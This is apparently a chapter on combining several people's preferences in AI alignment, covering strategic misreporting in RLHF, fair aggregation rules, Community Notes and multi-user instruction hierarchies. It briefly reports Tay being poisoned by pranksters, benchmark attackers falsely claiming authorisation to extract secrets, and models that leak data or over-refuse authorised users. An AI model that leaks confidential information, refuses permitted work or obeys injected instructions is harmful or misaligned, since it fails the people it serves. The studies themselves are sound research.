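In a one-person assistance game, the human and the robot share a goal, so she has no reason to deceive it. Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, extend the model to N humans and one robot. Each human tries to maximise her own private reward function, while the robot tries to maximise some combination of these functions, such as their sum. In the version they study most closely, the humans first demonstrate what they want and the robot then acts on what it has inferred. Gibbard's 1978 theorem applies if the demonstrations matter only through their effect on the robot.

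A common learning method describes each demonstration by a list of features and finds a policy whose features match the average across all the demonstrations. One person can steer this average by demonstrating

N × (the features she wants) − (the sum of everyone else's features).

With two people and one temperature, this gives 2 × 24 − 18 = 30, the false request in the office example. When no possible demonstration has exactly these features, she can choose the closest one. Fickinger and colleagues show that a computer can find the closest demonstration quickly, so the difficulty of the calculation does not prevent this kind of manipulation.

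Whether a person gains by exaggerating depends on what the robot's other teachers want. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in an earlier paper with the same main title, simulated a person who shared a robot with someone else. Her best demonstration was honest when their tastes overlapped, but not when the other person cared about something entirely different.

Fickinger and colleagues discuss the real case of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 to learn from conversation. In under 24 hours, pranksters had trained it to make racist remarks by sending it extreme messages. The researchers think this would not have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where offensive messages would have had consequences for the senders.

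The same idea could keep people honest in other demonstrations. If the software learns from the thermostats in people's own offices, anyone who demonstrates 30 °C has to sit in the heat. Let *c* be the weight a person puts on the results of her own demonstration, relative to the robot's later action. Suppose each demonstration is a single action and rewards are whole numbers from 0 to M. A false demonstration then loses her at least *c*, and can gain her at most M by changing the robot's action. If *c* is greater than M, she should be honest whatever the others do.

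That condition is demanding. In a simulated grid world, a strategic person had an incentive to be honest once the weight exceeded about 100. Few people would care that much about a short demonstration if the robot would serve them for years.

Smaller consequences can still help, as a vote with three people and three options shows. The option with the most votes wins, ties break at random, and each person's utilities add up to 1. Suppose Ruth's utilities are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the other two people vote for her second and third choices. If she votes for her favourite, the three-way tie is worth 1/3 to her on average. If she votes for her second choice, it wins and she gets 0.4. A false vote can benefit a person whenever their second choice is worth more than 1/3 to them, which is the case for 1/3 of all possible sets of utilities.

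Now suppose that Ruth also receives the utility of whatever she votes for, as she would if using an option counted as voting for it. An honest vote gives her 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83 and a false one 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, so she votes honestly. The share of possible sets of utilities in which a voter could gain by lying falls from 1/3 to 1/9. This share counts every possible set equally, so it doesn't estimate how many real voters would lie.

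### Strategyproof training from human feedback

Labellers' comparisons usually have no such consequences for them. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show how a labeller could exploit a system that adds up utilities. In a concrete version of their example, Ruth cares only about detail and Omar only about friendliness. Answer A scores 0.5 on both, while answer B scores 0.75 on detail and 0 on friendliness. A has the higher total, 1 to 0.75. If Ruth labels as though she disliked friendliness as much as she likes detail, A's total drops to 0.5 while B's stays at 0.75, so B wins. Ruth gains 0.25 and Omar loses 0.5. In the worst case, a single strategic labeller can destroy almost all the value of the trained policy.

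Preventing this completely can do just as much harm. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average utility, where k is the number of labellers. With 40 labellers, about as many as OpenAI had for InstructGPT, that is 2.5%. The proof treats the training method as a voting rule. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem then implies that a strategyproof rule must either follow one labeller's preferences or choose between two fixed answers, and either kind of rule may serve almost everyone badly.

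They therefore settle for a method that is approximately strategyproof, the *Pessimistic Median of MLEs* (maximum likelihood estimates):

1. Estimate how much each labeller values each feature, using only that person's comparisons, and attach a margin of error.
2. Take the median across labellers for each feature. The margins of error give a range of possible medians.
3. Choose the policy that does best under the least favourable medians in that range.

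The method requires that the policy can adjust each feature independently, which seems doubtful for features such as length and detail. If it can, and the comparisons cover the possible policies well, the most a labeller can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons per labeller. The loss in average utility is at most about √(d/k) + k√(d/n), where k is the number of labellers, ignoring constants and logarithms. With four times as many labellers, each would have to make 16 times as many comparisons to keep the second term from growing.

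The first term shrinks only if the median approaches the average as more labellers join. This is a reasonable assumption when opinions are spread evenly on both sides of the average, but not when a minority feels strongly. If two-thirds of people value friendliness at −1 and the rest value it at 9, the median is −1 and the system makes its answers less friendly, even though the average is about 2.3.

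### Following a person drawn at random

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) is about how to combine people's preferences, leaving aside how to estimate them. It focuses on *random dictatorship*, which picks a person at random for each question and gives the answer that person prefers. A person's report affects the answer only when that person is picked, so nobody gains by lying. Developers don't need a separate model for each person, because one model that answers at random with suitable probabilities can give each person the same expected utility as random dictatorship, exactly or as nearly as developers like.

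More rules are strategyproof in this setting than under Gibbard's theorems, because utilities are linear in known features and each question has only two possible answers. For example, taking a separate majority vote on each question is strategyproof.

Random dictatorship does not account for how strongly people feel. Suppose nine users each gain 1 unit from answer A over B, while a tenth gains 10 from B over A. B has the higher total, but the rule picks A 90% of the time, which is worse on average than tossing a coin. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that random dictatorship can deliver an arbitrarily small share of the achievable utility.

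They also measured the loss using real people's choices, setting zero utility at the level a coin toss would give. Random dictatorship lost 15.7% of the best possible total utility for kidney allocation, 26.0% for language model answers, 31.0% for food donations and 41.8% for trolley problems. These losses are large but far below the worst case, which requires a minority with intense preferences that these datasets mostly lack.

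Standard RLHF is close to random dictatorship if labellers always choose the answer they prefer. If their choices are noisy, each labeller can gain influence by choosing more consistently than her true preferences would lead her to. For example, a labeller who slightly prefers answer A, and would naturally choose it 73% of the time, can choose it every time. This is hardly a lie, and it may only mean that she is paying attention.

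This is compatible with the Borda example, where even decisive labellers could gain by lying, because the two systems use the scores differently. Wojtowicz and colleagues consider a model that chooses between pairs of answers like those in its training data. In the Borda example, the system gives only the top-scoring answer, so lowering a rival answer's score can change the result.

### Paying for honesty

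If people can pay money, a system can add up their utilities and still be strategyproof. Under the *Vickrey–Clarke–Groves* (VCG) mechanism, people report what each option is worth to them, the option with the highest total wins, and each person pays for any loss their report causes the others. Suppose 23 °C is worth £10 to Ruth and £3 each to Omar and Lena, while 19 °C is worth nothing to Ruth and £6 each to the others. The software picks 23 °C. Without Ruth's report, it would have picked 19 °C, and Omar and Lena would have been £6 better off in total, so Ruth pays £6 and still gains £4.

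If Omar claims that 19 °C is worth £20 to him, he gets it but pays £7 for a change worth £3 to him. But if he and Lena both claim £20, 19 °C wins and neither pays anything, because either claim would have been enough without the other. The Stanford chapter warns about such collusion, and about one person using fake identities to do the same thing. The mechanism may also need a subsidy in complex settings, and Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical. Researchers are still adapting auctions to AI. The survey *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) describes a "token auction" in which language models represent the bidders and the outcome is a generated text.

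*Peer prediction* instead pays labellers according to how their reports relate to other people's. It is mainly meant to reward careful work when nobody can check the answers. The payments are hard to design because people look for easy ways to earn them. The Stanford chapter describes a peer-grading scheme in which students could score 96% for accuracy by giving everyone a mark of 80%.

In *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) have each person rank several items and pay her for every pair she orders the same way as a randomly chosen peer. They prove that if the peer is honest, honesty gives her the best chance of reaching any given level of payment, so she should be honest even if she dislikes risk. However, people could also earn the maximum by all ranking the items in the order shown on the screen. The researchers rule this out by assuming that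 nobody can coordinate on labels such as an item's position. Designers could make this assumption more realistic by shuffling the items for each person.

The proof assumes that everyone sees a noisy version of the same true order. This suits questions of quality, such as which of two proofs is clearer, but not differences in taste, because someone who knows she is in a minority can earn more by reporting the majority's ranking. *Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) relies on a related assumption for a scheme in which each person compares only one pair. Paying for agreement could therefore hide the disagreements that a system serving several people needs to take into account.

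### Do people misreport to AI systems?

People change their behaviour when they know a system is learning from it. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) had 750 people use a music player. Some were told the algorithm relied mainly on likes and dislikes, and they used those buttons 1.9 times as much as people who were told it tracked listening time. Nearly half of the participants said they adapted their behaviour on real platforms, and some ignored songs they liked to avoid getting too many similar ones. But these people were mostly trying to get better recommendations, and they weren't competing with other users.

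In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024), participants played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and both get nothing if the other refuses. Across five experiments, people who thought they were training an AI sought fairer splits, whether or not they could benefit from the training. The change persisted after they learned the training was over. Each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants and payouts of only $1 to $6, according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. A follow-up, *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), found that people rejected unfair offers even when accepting them would have earned more, both immediately and later. They seemed to be following an intuition about fairness, whereas the theorems assume that people calculate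 their own gain.

None of these experiments made people compete over a shared decision, so they don't show how often users would exaggerate to get their way at others' expense. Tay shows that some users will mislead a system for fun. Others misreport out of consideration, like the people in von Frankenberg's survey who kept quiet about discomfort. Using the median request can keep people from gaining by exaggerating, but it still misses requests that people were too polite to make.

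## Fair shares, personal rights and separate answers for separate people

Even when everyone reports honestly and their utilities share a common scale, a system still has to decide how much it matters who benefits. Suppose an assistant can choose between two outcomes for a group. In the first, everyone gets a utility of 2. In the second, half the group gets 3 and the other half gets 1. The table shows each outcome's scores, calculated using one person from each half.

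| Rule | 2 for everyone | 3 for half, 1 for half | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2 + 2 = 4 | 3 + 1 = 4 | Tie |
| Product | 2 × 2 = 4 | 3 × 1 = 3 | First |
| Minimum | 2 | 1 | First |

The product is also called *Nash welfare*, after the mathematician John Nash, who used it in a 1950 theory of bargaining. It is a compromise between the sum and the minimum. If the luckier half got 5 instead of 3, the second outcome would have the higher sum and product, but the first would still have the higher minimum.

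Harsanyi justified using the sum by imagining an impartial observer who has an even chance of being in either half and so is indifferent between the two outcomes. The philosopher John Rawls objected that this treats a group as if it were one person. Half the people will certainly end up with 1, and the others' gains don't benefit them.

The product needs no common unit, because doubling all of Ruth's utilities doubles both products and leaves the ranking unchanged. But it needs a zero point, and moving that point can change the ranking. If everyone's utilities are 10 higher, the products are 144 and 143, and the second outcome wins once the luckier half gets about 3.1 on the original scale, rather than more than 4. If everyone's utilities are 1 lower, the second outcome scores zero however much the luckier half gains. Nash set the zero at what each person gets if bargaining fails, which is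 harder to define for the users of a chatbot.

People who favour maximising the lowest utility argue that the worst-off have the strongest complaint. They often cite Rawls, although his rule concerned goods such as income and opportunities, not utility. Taken literally, maximising the lowest utility ranks 2 for everyone above 1.9 for one person and 100 for a million others, which few people would accept.

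### Training for the worst-served group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, apply the minimum to language models. Their method first sorts labellers into groups without being told who belongs where. It starts with several reward models, assigns each labeller to the one that best predicts her choices, refits each model to its own labellers, and repeats. It then looks for the policy

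π* = arg max_π min_g E[r_g(answer)],

where r_g is group *g*'s reward model, with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. At each training step, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest average reward and adjusts the language model in that group's favour.

In the main experiment, GPT-4 simulated two groups of labellers with different tastes. When one group outnumbered the other ten to one, a single reward model predicted the smaller group's choices correctly only 42% of the time, which is worse than chance. The researchers then measured how often the labellers in each group preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's.

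| Training | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model, groups 10 to 1 | 55.1% | 45.1% |
| One reward model, equal groups | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5% | 60.0% |

The second group gained a lot and the first lost nothing. But the MaxMin reward models seem to have learned from equal groups, so the middle row is the fairer comparison. The test also used only 50 prompts. Another problem is that comparisons show only the differences between a group's scores, so which group has the "lowest" reward, and therefore the objective itself, depends on where the developers set each model's zero.

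Later work has mostly tried to reduce the computation the idea requires or apply it earlier in training. *MPO* (2025) reports that balancing competing objectives makes training unstable and that training several reward models takes a lot of computation. It proposes a step that needs less computation and is applied after training. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) argues that the harm to minorities begins when developers fit the reward model, so later corrections don't address the cause. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) considers whose feedback to collect. It also describes a method by Zhong and colleagues that learns a reward for each party and can train one policy for the sum, product or minimum of those rewards.

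### Sharing out repeated decisions

A group that makes many decisions can be fair over the whole series without finding a compromise each time. Suppose 100 colleagues have ten team lunches a year, and 60 always want curry while 40 always want pizza. Majority rule gives them curry at all ten lunches. A *proportional* rule gives them curry at six and pizza at four.

The three ways of combining utilities divide the lunches differently. If there are *x* curry lunches, each curry lover gets *x* and each pizza lover gets 10 − *x*.

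- The sum is 60x + 40(10 − x) = 400 + 20x, which is highest at ten curry lunches.
- The minimum is highest at five of each.
- The product is x⁶⁰ × (10 − x)⁴⁰. It is highest where 60/x = 40/(10 − x), which gives six curry lunches and four pizza lunches.

Maximising the product therefore gives proportional shares here and lowers total utility from 600 to 520. Maximising the minimum utility lowers the total to 500 and ignores group sizes, so a single pizza lover among 100 people would still get half of the lunches.

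Picking a person at random before each lunch would also give six and four on average. But the split would be exactly six and four only about 25% of the time, and the pizza lovers would occasionally get nothing all year. Keeping a record fixes this, though it gives people a reason to claim they disliked a lunch they enjoyed so they are owed another. Counting decisions also treats every lunch as equally important. If the smaller side cares mainly about the Christmas lunch, it might give up three others for it, and tokens like those in the Stockholm heating simulation would allow that trade.

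Language models usually don't share out their answers like this, because both RLHF and Nash learning can give a bare majority its preferred answer every time. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang et al., 2025) instead requires the probability of each group's favourite answer to be at least a fraction α of the group's share of the population. When α is 1, the probabilities match the population shares exactly.

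No method can guarantee exact shares from pooled comparisons. Suppose half of a population ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pair is tied, and B is nobody's favourite. If instead half rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B, every pair is again tied, but B is the favourite of half the population. Kim and colleagues' algorithm works out which group sizes fit the comparisons and chooses a policy that does reasonably well for all of those sizes. It also limits how much a group can gain by misreporting.

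Their definition counts only first choices. A compromise that everyone ranks second would get no share under exact proportionality, even if people would much prefer it to a random draw between the favourites.

### Preferences about other people's lives

If the colleagues could order separately, everyone could have the lunch they wanted. But some people also care what others eat. A vegetarian may want nobody at the table to order meat. The Stanford chapter calls a preference *nosy* if it concerns what happens to other people, and *private* if it concerns only the person's own experience. Some nosy preferences are reasonable, such as not wanting strangers to get instructions for building a bomb. Most RLHF comparisons are partly nosy too, because labellers judge answers that other people will receive.

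In 1970 the economist Amartya Sen proved that personal freedom can conflict with unanimous agreement when people have preferences about each other's private choices. His example involves a prude, a lewd reader and one copy of a scandalous book.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reader reads it |
| Lewd reader | Prude reads it | Lewd reader reads it | Nobody reads it |

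The prude would rather read the book himself than let it corrupt the lewd reader, who would most enjoy seeing the prude read it. Suppose each has the right to decide whether he reads it. The prude would rather nobody read it than read it himself, so "nobody" must rank above "prude". The lewd reader would rather read it than have nobody read it, so "lewd reader" must rank above "nobody". But both prefer the prude reading it to the lewd reader reading it, so by the Pareto condition "prude" must rank above "lewd reader", which makes the ranking circular. By Sen's theorem, no rule can handle every set of preferences, respect the Pareto condition and give even two people one such personal choice each.

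Philosophers and economists have proposed several ways out:

- *Let people trade their rights.* The prude could agree to read the book if the lewd reader promises not to. Gibbard developed a version of this in 1974, in which people can waive a right when using it would leave them worse off. But once the deal is made, both would rather break it, and enforcing it would mean checking what they read in private.
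- *Weaken the Pareto condition.* Sen suggested that someone who respects other people's freedom may not want all of his own preferences to count. If the prude doesn't want his views on the lewd reader's reading to count, there is no longer a unanimous preference to respect.
- *Treat rights as limits on what the group decides.* The philosopher Robert Nozick argued that people first exercise their rights, and the group then chooses among whatever options remain. The lewd reader reads the book and the prude doesn't, even though both would prefer the reverse.

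The third approach seems best suited to an assistant that serves strangers, since the assistant doesn't have to negotiate deals over their private lives or judge their motives. The approach sometimes misses an outcome that everyone would prefer. Designers also have to decide what counts as private. A request for bomb instructions clearly doesn't, even if the person reads them alone.

### Spite and sadism

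Adding up utilities gives worse results when people enjoy seeing others harmed. Suppose ten colleagues would each gain 1 unit from watching Ruth shiver, and she would lose 6. A system that counts every preference would turn off her heating, because their total gain exceeds her loss.

Harsanyi, who had argued for adding utilities, wrote in 1977 that preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment or malice should not count. He based utilitarianism on goodwill towards others, and he thought goodwill towards one person can't require helping him hurt another. Excluding these preferences would protect Ruth, but Harsanyi's theorem doesn't imply that they should be excluded. It starts from people's preferences as they are, so leaving some out requires a separate moral judgement.

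Ignoring the pleasure people take in someone else's discomfort can also block things that everyone wants. Suppose a manager volunteers to be soaked with water at the office party, and her staff pay a charity for the chance to do it. She is glad to raise the money, and they enjoy her discomfort. If a system doesn't count their enjoyment, they seem to be paying for nothing, and it might cancel the event.

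Other cases are hard to classify. Someone who resents a colleague's higher pay for the same work may be envious or may have a fair complaint. Wanting a criminal punished can come from cruelty or a sense of justice. A system that has only Omar's vote for a colder room can't determine whether he likes the cold or dislikes Ruth. Jeremy Bentham, one of the founders of utilitarianism, would have rejected the exclusion. He held that even a malicious pleasure is good in itself, and bad only because of the harm it does. On that view the ten colleagues' pleasure counts, and only a larger harm to Ruth could outweigh it.

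A right to a reasonably warm room would protect Ruth without anyone having to work out why the others voted as they did. But it would protect her only from the harms it covers.

### When separate answers are possible

A group needs a single decision when its members must share the same result, such as a room's temperature or a rule about who may speak at a meeting. Many requests to a language model don't require a shared result. If Ruth wants short answers and Omar wants long ones, the model can give each of them what they want.

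*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives a simple example of how separate answers can raise average utility. Half the users get a utility of 1 from the first of two answers and 0 from the second, and the other half get the reverse. Any shared answer, or random mix of the two, has an average utility of ½. Giving each half the answer it prefers raises the average to 1.

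This is harder when groups overlap. A user may be a teenager, a nurse and a beginner at chess, and ten such groups can overlap in up to 1,024 ways, which would leave little data for each combination. Brodkey and colleagues' algorithm uses a single comparison per user to learn one policy that takes a user's group memberships into account. With enough data, each group's distortion is no worse than the best bound that Gölz and colleagues proved for a whole population, and it approaches 1, meaning no loss, if the group's members share a favourite answer. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group's distortion averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. The method requires developers to name the groups in advance, and it helps only if the groups want different things.

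Developers can also prepare for disagreement without knowing who belongs to which group. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) proposes a set of reward models that disagree as often as people do. If 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, about 60% of the reward models should score A higher, and the same should hold for every other pair. Developers can then use each reward model to train a separate version of the language model. But matching every pair doesn't guarantee that the set contains views people hold. In the earlier example with tied pairs, one reward model could rank the answers A, B, C and another could rank them C, B, A. Together they would be perfectly calibrated for a population in which half the people rank the answers B, A, C and the other half rank them C, A, B.

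A third approach is to put several views into one answer. Researchers call this *Overton pluralism*, after the Overton window, the range of opinions considered acceptable in public debate. If a user asks whether it is wrong to eat meat, a model could set out the main positions and the reasons for each. This doesn't require any information about the user. But someone still has to decide which views to include, and giving equal space to a well-supported claim and a baseless one would mislead people. This approach also doesn't help when the system has to choose a single action, such as which restaurant to book for the evening.

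Personalisation has limits even where it is technically easy. One person's answer can affect others, as when an assistant helps someone write a cruel message to a colleague. People may also prefer answers that confirm what they already believe. If two users disagree about whether an election was stolen and each gets the answer they like, both will be satisfied but at least one will be misinformed. They may also find it harder to argue about what to do, because they no longer start from the same facts. A test on coffee can't show how serious these problems are, since nobody is misled by getting the coffee they like. A reasonable compromise is to personalise tone, length and matters of taste, but not factual claims.

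### Community Notes and the bridging score

Some answers lose their purpose if different people see different versions. Community Notes, which began in 2021 as Birdwatch on Twitter (now X), lets users write notes that add context to misleading posts, and everyone who sees a post sees the same note. At first, a note appeared if at least 84% of its raters found it helpful, so a large group with the same politics could get a note shown even if others rejected it.

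Its developers describe the replacement in Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues' *Birdwatch* (2022). The algorithm tries to predict each rating, where 1 means helpful and 0 means unhelpful:

r̂_un = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n.

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes helpful, i_u is how lenient rater *u* is, and i_n is how helpful note *n* is in general. The last term covers viewpoint. If the rater's number f_u and the note's number f_n have the same sign, the model predicts a higher rating. The algorithm infers all of these numbers from who rated which notes and how, without data on anyone's politics. The fit penalises large values of μ, i_u and i_n five times as heavily as large viewpoint numbers, so it attributes as much of the ratings as it can to viewpoint. A note appears if its i_n is at least 0.40.

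Suppose each rater has a viewpoint of −1 or +1, and μ + i_u is 0.3 for all of them. If we ignore the penalties, two notes would be scored as follows.

| | Side +1 (90 raters) | Side −1 (10 raters) | Overall | i_n | f_n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan note | 100% helpful | 0% helpful | 90% | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Bridging note | 80% helpful | 80% helpful | 80% | 0.5 | 0 |

The old rule would have shown only the partisan note, and the new one shows only the bridging note. Extra raters on one side don't help the partisan note, because the model attributes their favorable ratings to their viewpoint.

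The algorithm also needs at least five ratings for each note and ten from each rater. After a first pass, it drops raters whose early ratings matched the provisional verdicts less than 66% of the time, along with people who wrote too many unhelpful notes, and runs again. In the original data, these filters removed about half the raters. They keep out careless and malicious raters, but can also remove people who are often in an honest minority.

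Wojcik and colleagues tested the notes in surveys of Twitter users. In one, people who saw notes chosen by algorithms of this type were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading post than people who saw no note. For notes chosen by the 84% rule, the figure was 22%. But the developers used that survey to choose between algorithms, which tends to overstate the winner's effect. In a later survey the effect was 26%. The new method also raised the notes' helpfulness ratings, by about 3 percentage points among Democrats and 10 among Republicans.

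The change may have affected the raters too. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compared ratings from before and after the 2022 switch. Contributors became less clearly divided into two opposing camps, even though the share of negative interactions rose from 32% to 39%. Independent evaluators gave the later notes higher scores on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. Other things on the platform changed over the same period, so the study can't show that the algorithm was the cause.

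*From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), a review of the program, cites a fall of nearly 50% in reposts once a note appears. But most notes never appear, or appear too late. Bertani and colleagues report that only about 13% of posts with at least one proposed note ever display one, on average 26 hours after the post. Half of a post's reposts typically happen within about six hours, and if the remainder keeps halving at that rate, about 95% have happened by hour 26. Ahead of the 2026 US midterm elections, the monitoring company NewsGuard found that 93.1% of the false election claims it checked on X had no note, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026).

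Some of this comes from requiring agreement between people who usually disagree. A true note stays hidden if one side refuses to accept it, and Bertani and colleagues observe that the most polarising posts seem least likely to get a note. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found in simulations that the algorithm suppresses a substantial fraction of helpful notes. Part of the delay may be avoidable. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) point out that once the algorithm has allowed for viewpoint, it gives careful and careless raters the same influence, which slows agreement. They propose estimating how well each rater's judgements track quality.

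AI can speed up writing notes. Eight AI bots now write half of X's notes, according to a headline on Indicator's *AI Community Notes tracker*. For health posts, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found a median wait of 10.4 hours for the first note and another 7.2 hours for a verdict. It also found that 87.9% of notes never got enough ratings for a verdict. Bots that write notes within minutes could remove most of the first wait, but they would give human raters more notes to rate.

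## How AI systems serve groups today

Developers usually train language models to handle conflicting instructions by following an order of authority, rather than by weighing people's interests against each other. This settles a conflict between a company and its customer, but doesn't help much when two people with equal standing, such as Ruth and Omar, want different things.

### Whose instructions come first

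OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, ranks instructions by their source:

1. *Root* rules come from OpenAI, and nobody can override them in a conversation.
2. *System* rules also come from OpenAI, and can vary with the product or the user's age.
3. *Developer* instructions come from whoever builds a product on the model, such as a shop with a customer service chatbot.
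4. *User* instructions come from the person using the product.
5. *Guidelines* are OpenAI's defaults, which a developer or user can override even by implication.

According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, for example, the model should generally insult a user who asks it to "roast" them, because the request outranks a default against abuse, but it should refuse to help a user make a bomb, because that request conflicts with a hard safety rule. The present order dates from September 2025, and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list no change to it up to August 2026.

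Developers outrank users partly because OpenAI expects competition to protect users from overly restrictive products. That is plausible for someone choosing between shopping apps, but less so for an employee who has to use the assistant her employer bought.

Third parties are not part of the order of authority. If the model reads an email for Ruth, instructions in the email carry no authority by default, whoever wrote them. Root rules protect third parties from serious harms such as violence and mass surveillance, but only the model's defaults protect them from smaller harms.

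Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models has a similar but looser order. Anthropic gets the most trust, followed by operators (the businesses that build on Claude) and then users, although users keep some protections that operators can't remove. An operator can also divide authority among users, for example by putting one in charge of a project's design and another in charge of its budget.

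OpenAI's order of authority has only one level for users. When two instructions at the same level conflict, the later one normally replaces the earlier one. This works well when one person changes her mind. But if Ruth asks a shared assistant for 23 °C and Omar then asks for 19 °C, an assistant that follows the rule literally will choose 19 °C until Ruth writes again. A sensible model would probably point out the disagreement, but the order of authority includes no guidance on how to resolve disagreements between users.

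### Following instructions from several people

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, tested 26 models on Muses-Bench, a benchmark with three tasks. None of the chat interfaces they used had separate roles for several end users, so they put everyone's messages, labelled with names, into a single user's turn.

In the first, users with different levels of authority send instructions at the same time. A chief executive might order work on a new product to stop while an engineer asks for help continuing it. The model lists the instructions it accepts, then carries them out. Its choices get an F1 score, which is twice the number of correctly accepted instructions divided by the sum of the number it accepted and the number it should have accepted. If it accepts three instructions, including the only two it should have accepted, it scores 4/5, or 80%. A separate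 score measures whether its answers meet checkable requirements, such as a word limit.

In the second task, the model guards confidential information such as a salary database. Some users are allowed to see it, and others try to get it without permission, for example by falsely claiming to be authorised. One score measures how well the model keeps the information from unauthorised users, and another measures how well it serves authorised ones.

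The third task is to schedule a meeting. The model has to find out when people are free, sometimes by asking for details they haven't volunteered. It succeeds if it finds a time that suits everyone who must attend, without making up anyone's availability.

| Model | Choosing instructions | Carrying them out | Privacy | Usefulness to authorised users | Meetings | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
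| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 | 90.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 | 87.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 | 85.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 | 83.0 |

GPT-5.6 Sol almost never revealed a secret but often failed to help people who were entitled to the information. Claude Sonnet 5 was more useful to them, but its privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round of conversation to 91.1 in the tenth.

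Nearly all the models carried out instructions less accurately when users disagreed. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell from 94.2% to 86.8%, and GLM-5.3's from 94.2% to 91.2%. Conflict may not explain the whole drop. When Yang and colleagues gave four older models the same instructions from one user at a time, Qwen3-30B no longer did worse on those from the conflict cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still scored 66.5% on them and 87.3% on the others, so the instructions in the conflict cases may have been harder for that model.

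The same four models also repeated the other two tasks with a single person speaking. GPT-5.2 served an authorised user 99.5% of the time when they were alone, but 60.3% of the time in a group that included attackers. However, it leaked secrets in 32% of conversations when alone with an attacker, and leaked none in the group. The presence of legitimate users seems to have prompted the model to apply the access rules, while the presence of attackers seems to have made it refuse everyone too readily. In the meeting task, success rose by 15 to 32 percentage points when one organiser answered for all the participants, with their calendars unchanged. Much of the difficulty therefore comes from keeping track of several people.

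Muses-Bench tests whether a model complies with rules set by someone else. The first task supplies the order of authority, and the second supplies a list of who may see what. The third gives people equal weight, but the model succeeds only by finding a meeting time that all the required attendees can make, so it never has to choose whom to disappoint. A model could score 100 on every task and still have no fair way to set the temperature for Ruth, Omar and Lena. Yang and colleagues describe their fixed hierarchy as "a benchmark parameter, not a recommendation", and warn that authority based on seniority could reinforce existing inequalities of power. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the four models, seemed to assume such a hierarchy already. Its accuracy fell by 6.7 points when the prompt gave the most authority to people with junior job titles.

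The users were simulated too, with another language model, DeepSeek-V3, playing them in the second and third tasks. When the researchers replaced it with a weaker model, meeting success fell by 3 to 28 points, so the scores are better for comparing models than for predicting how well a model would do in a real office.

### Many levels of authority

An organisation may have more levels of authority than a chief executive and an engineer. A group chat can have administrators, moderators and ordinary members, and a company's assistant may also read several sets of written guidelines. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 853 tasks with up to 12 levels. Each instruction carried a number, and when two conflicted, the model had to follow the one with the lower number. In a typical coding task, one instruction might require two-space indents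 while a higher-priority one required tabs.

The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, completed 42.7% of the tasks. GPT-5.4 completed 39.4%, even though OpenAI had reported more than 99% for the earlier GPT-5 on tests with two levels. The scoring was strict, since missing one instruction meant failing the whole task. A coding task has six winning style instructions on average, so a model that followed each one 87% of the time, with independent errors, would pass only about 43% of such tasks. But accuracy also fell when the researchers added levels and kept the number of winning instructions fixed, which strict scoring can't explain. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 24.1 points lower on the hardest version than on the easiest.

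Changing the notation so that a higher number meant higher priority also lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy on the coding tasks by 8.4 points, although the order of the instructions was the same. Its coding accuracy rose from 15.5% with no reasoning to 60.9% at the highest reasoning setting. The models tested were the leading ones of early 2026, and newer ones may do better.

In this test, the researchers assigned priorities to instructions at random. A model serving a real group would also have to remember who said what and who has authority over which subject. Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) find in *GroupMemBench* that current memory systems lose much of this information because developers built them for conversations with one person.

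### Keeping one person's information from another

An assistant that serves a group also has to decide what it may tell each person. Suppose Ruth has told her assistant that she can't travel in March because of medical treatment. If a colleague asks the assistant in a team chat whether she can attend a conference that month, it should say that she is unavailable but not why.

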